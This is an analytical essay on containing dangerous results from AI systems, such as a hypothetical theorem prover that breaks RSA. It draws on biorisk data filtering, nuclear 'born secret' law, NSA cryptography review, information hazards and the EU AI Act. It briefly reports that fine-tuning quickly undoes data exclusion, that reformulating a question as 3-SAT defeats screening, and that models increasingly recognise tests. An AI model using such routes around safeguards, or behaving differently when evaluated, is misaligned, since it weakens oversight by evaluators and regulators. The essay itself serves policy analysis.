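An attacker may not need the missing data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a genome model that was trained further on viruses, with one species held out. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model predicted the held-out species' sequences about as well as the kind of harmless DNA it had originally learned from. Maiwald and colleagues found that learning carried over much less between whole families of viruses. The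 two results are compatible, because species in the same genus are much more closely related than species in different families. Together they suggest that controls on data should cover entire families.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much each type could add to a model's dangerous abilities. More than 100 researchers endorsed some form of data control at a 2025 conference. Such controls would hinder defenders too, since people who design vaccines need to predict how a virus will mutate.

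Excluding material from training protects against less in mathematics than in biology. A model can't deduce a virus's genome from general principles, but facts about factoring follow from axioms that every prover needs. If a developer left all the cryptography papers out of the proof-only system's training, the system could still rediscover what they contain, though it would take longer. Exclusion can still keep out knowledge of people and computer networks, but only while the developer keeps the trained model secure, because a thief could train it further on ordinary text.

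### Restricting tools and users

Removing a system's tools and network connection lowers its performance and, as the sandboxed attack on HAWK showed, does not limit how people use its answers. Developers can limit that use through tiered access, which gives vetted users the full system and everyone else a restricted version or none. Several companies took a related precaution in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. The same report warns that such testing has become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested.

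Screening questions would be difficult in mathematics. A user who wants to factor a number can rewrite the problem as a 3-SAT formula whose solution gives the factors. A reviewer would see thousands of clauses about unnamed true-or-false variables, which could just as easily represent a timetabling problem. Checking users' identities is therefore more promising than screening their questions, but it also excludes some legitimate users. A student who designs a new signature scheme might be unable to test it against the best available prover, while a well-funded attacker might get access through a front company.

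### Secret from the moment of creation

Governments have tried to control results directly, most ambitiously in nuclear physics. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, unless the government releases it. The rule has no exception for someone who works out such information at home from public sources. On its face, the rule would also cover a bomb design that came from an AI.

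The government soon had evidence that others could rediscover the theory. Between 1964 and 1967, in the Nth Country Experiment, the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the article together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. No higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

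Secrecy probably slowed some nuclear weapons programmes, but less than the scarcity of fissile material did. An attack on encryption has no comparable bottleneck.

Withholding research can also reveal the secret it is meant to protect. American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading physicists no longer appeared in the journals, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

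### Voluntary review in cryptography

A milder system grew out of a dispute about cryptography. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned a professional society for engineers that its cryptography conferences might break arms export rules. He wrote as a private citizen, but the letter alarmed researchers. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Martin Hellman presented his students' papers that autumn. MIT delayed mailing copies of the RSA paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, then lifted both after public protests.

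The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a legal power to review papers. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary trial instead. An author could send the agency a manuscript before publication, and the agency could ask for changes or a delay and explain why. If they disagreed, either side could consult a small advisory committee, but the author could still publish. George Davida, a member of the group whose own patent application had been under a secrecy order, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrain research.

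The agency objected to few of the papers it saw, and the arrangement gradually fell out of use. It had modest success at avoiding conflict, but it is weak evidence about containment, because authors who expected an objection could choose not to submit their papers and researchers abroad had no reason to take part. The system also relied on a slow flow of papers from a small community whose members mostly knew each other, and neither condition holds when AI produces the results.

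### When somebody else can find it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. Bostrom distinguished several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genome of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many publicly known facts is the dangerous one.

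These distinctions help an author decide what to withhold. Maiwald and colleagues recognised that their conclusion, that filters take few resources to undo, might be an information hazard. They published it because people who rely on filters need to know, but withheld their models, the filtered data and the code for the further training.

Withholding a result works only until somebody else finds it. In 1974 IBM researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. They kept it secret at the NSA's request while making their own cipher resistant to it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it around 1990, so the secret lasted about 16 years. Britain's secret version of RSA preceded the public one by only four years.

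A simple model shows what determines the delay. Suppose k other groups are looking for a result, each would take T years on average to find it, and each is equally likely to succeed at any time. If they work independently, the chance that none finds it within m years is

e^(−km/T).

Suppose T is ten years and defenders need five years to replace a system. With one rival group, the secret has a 61% chance of lasting long enough. With five rivals the chance falls to 8%, and with 20 it is about one in 20,000. Announcing that a weakness exists can shorten the search. If it halved T, the chance with one rival would fall from 61% to 37%.

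AI probably raises k, because more people can search, and lowers T, because each search goes faster. Secrecy should therefore give defenders less time than it did in the 1970s, unless only a few companies have models good enough to find the result. Defenders can respond by reducing m, the only one of these numbers they control.

### Telling the defenders first

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and publish after a repair or a deadline, often 90 days. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives defenders a head start and still leaves a public record. It suits mathematics less well because an encryption method has no single maker to tell and takes far longer than 90 days to replace.

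Governments are an obvious place to report such a result, but some also want to use it. Chiodo recalls that the NSA kept a flaw in Windows from Microsoft for more than five years. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Criminals built it into WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. Chiodo's warning about tools that are "Hard to make, easy to lose, and devastating if lost" applies even more strongly to algorithms, because they can be smaller. In another of his examples, the tables needed to break one widely shared encryption setting would have filled about six terabytes, small enough for a backpack, whereas a fast factoring program might fit in an email.

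Early disclosure would have been better for the hospitals but worse for the agency's intelligence work. A sensible rule would require anyone who receives a hazardous result to begin protecting users by a fixed date, even if the details stay secret for longer. The December disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI partly followed this approach. The reported request for a pause went further and would slow discovery itself, which Goldwasser opposes.

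### What mathematicians propose

Chiodo teaches an exercise in which a student discovers that Eve can read the encrypted messages between Alice and Bob. Most students want to warn Alice and Bob. When they are told that Eve works for the police and suspects the pair of a crime, they would rather help her. They change their minds again when they learn that Alice and Bob may be political dissidents in a country with a poor human rights record. The mathematics is the same each time, so the student could not work out whom to inform by inspecting the proof.

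He also argues that refusing can matter even though somebody else might do the work, because few people have the skills and a new team may struggle to take over a half-finished project. Even a delay can prevent harm if the opportunity passes or the leadership changes. He advises colleagues to agree in advance on what they won't build, so that an employer can't just give the work to one of them when another refuses. AI weakens the argument about scarce skills, since a company with a strong prover needs fewer willing mathematicians. Delay can still help, as long as the company's rivals aren't close behind.

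Chiodo thinks an oath like the one doctors take would not be enough. Mathematics has no licensing body to enforce it, and a mathematician has no single patient whose interests come first. By 2009, only 75 researchers had signed an oath proposed for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. He recommends starting with mission statements at universities and companies, then adding ethics courses, an international code that puts the public interest first, and complaints procedures whose findings the mathematical societies would publish. He also offers a ten-stage workflow for individual projects, which begins with deciding whether to do the work and ends with planning for emergencies.

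These proposals could influence which problems people choose, but they have no legal force, and a company can ignore a society its staff never joined.

Efforts to contain the effects can also conflict with other values. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) asks mathematicians to follow open science, insist on peer-reviewed publication, weigh the consequences of their research and withdraw from harmful work. A mathematician can do all of this for most theorems, but publishing an attack on RSA would make it available to every attacker, and the declaration gives no rule for deciding when to withhold a result.

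### How the law defines a narrow system

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, according to the text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws. *Recital 25* of the Act bases this exemption on respect for the freedom of science. A general-purpose chatbot remains subject to the Act even when a mathematician uses it to prove theorems.

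The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which its *Article 3* defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

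The proof-only system would fit awkwardly into these categories. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 chip-days. At a roughly guessed 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, that is about 7 × 10²³ operations. A similar system would therefore meet the size test, and it writes a kind of text. But the law firm Freshfields notes that large models limited to narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, don't count as general-purpose. A developer could argue that proving theorems is one task, though a regulator could answer that a system that writes a program for any formal specification does a great many. If the system served only scientific research, it and its output would be exempt either way.

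It is also unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company never releases. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, describes a reading in which it does, unless the models' sole purpose is scientific research, but calls the question open. The Commission treats research and development before release as outside the Act. A company that used an unreleased general-purpose model to look for weaknesses in encryption might therefore have no duties under the Act.

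Two proposals from 2025 would stop development of the most dangerous general AI and still permit narrow systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent AI that combines high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy. He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, limit how fast systems run, and hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties. Systems that are clearly weak, narrow or passive would face lighter rules. The proof-only system is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, so Aguirre's scheme would favour it.

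The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement relies mainly on limiting computing power. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², with possible exemptions for fields that the supervising body considers safe, such as medical technology. On the rough estimate above, a prover of AlphaProof's size would be legal but monitored, and one trained with twice the computation would need an exemption. The draft also restricts research that would make advanced AI easier to build, whoever does it. This restriction would cover a better training algorithm found by the prover, but not an attack on encryption.

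| Rule | Does it regulate the proof-only system? | Does it regulate the results? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the system serves only research | No | No, the exemption includes output |
| EU AI Act, if a company sells access | Perhaps, if the system counts as general-purpose | Not directly |
| Aguirre's proposal | Lightly, below the computing caps | Not directly, though developers could be liable for harm |
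| Draft agreement | Yes, above 10²² operations | Only research that advances AI |
| US Atomic Energy Act | No | Yes, if they concern nuclear weapons |

The modern definitions mostly depend on how general or large a system is, so a small, specialised prover can fall outside them and still return a program that breaks RSA. A "born secret" rule for cryptography would close that gap, but it would have serious drawbacks. A student who found a fast factoring method could not legally warn the banks whose keys it could break. Designers of new cryptographic systems could no longer learn from public attacks like the one on HAWK. The rule would also bind only researchers in countries that adopted it.
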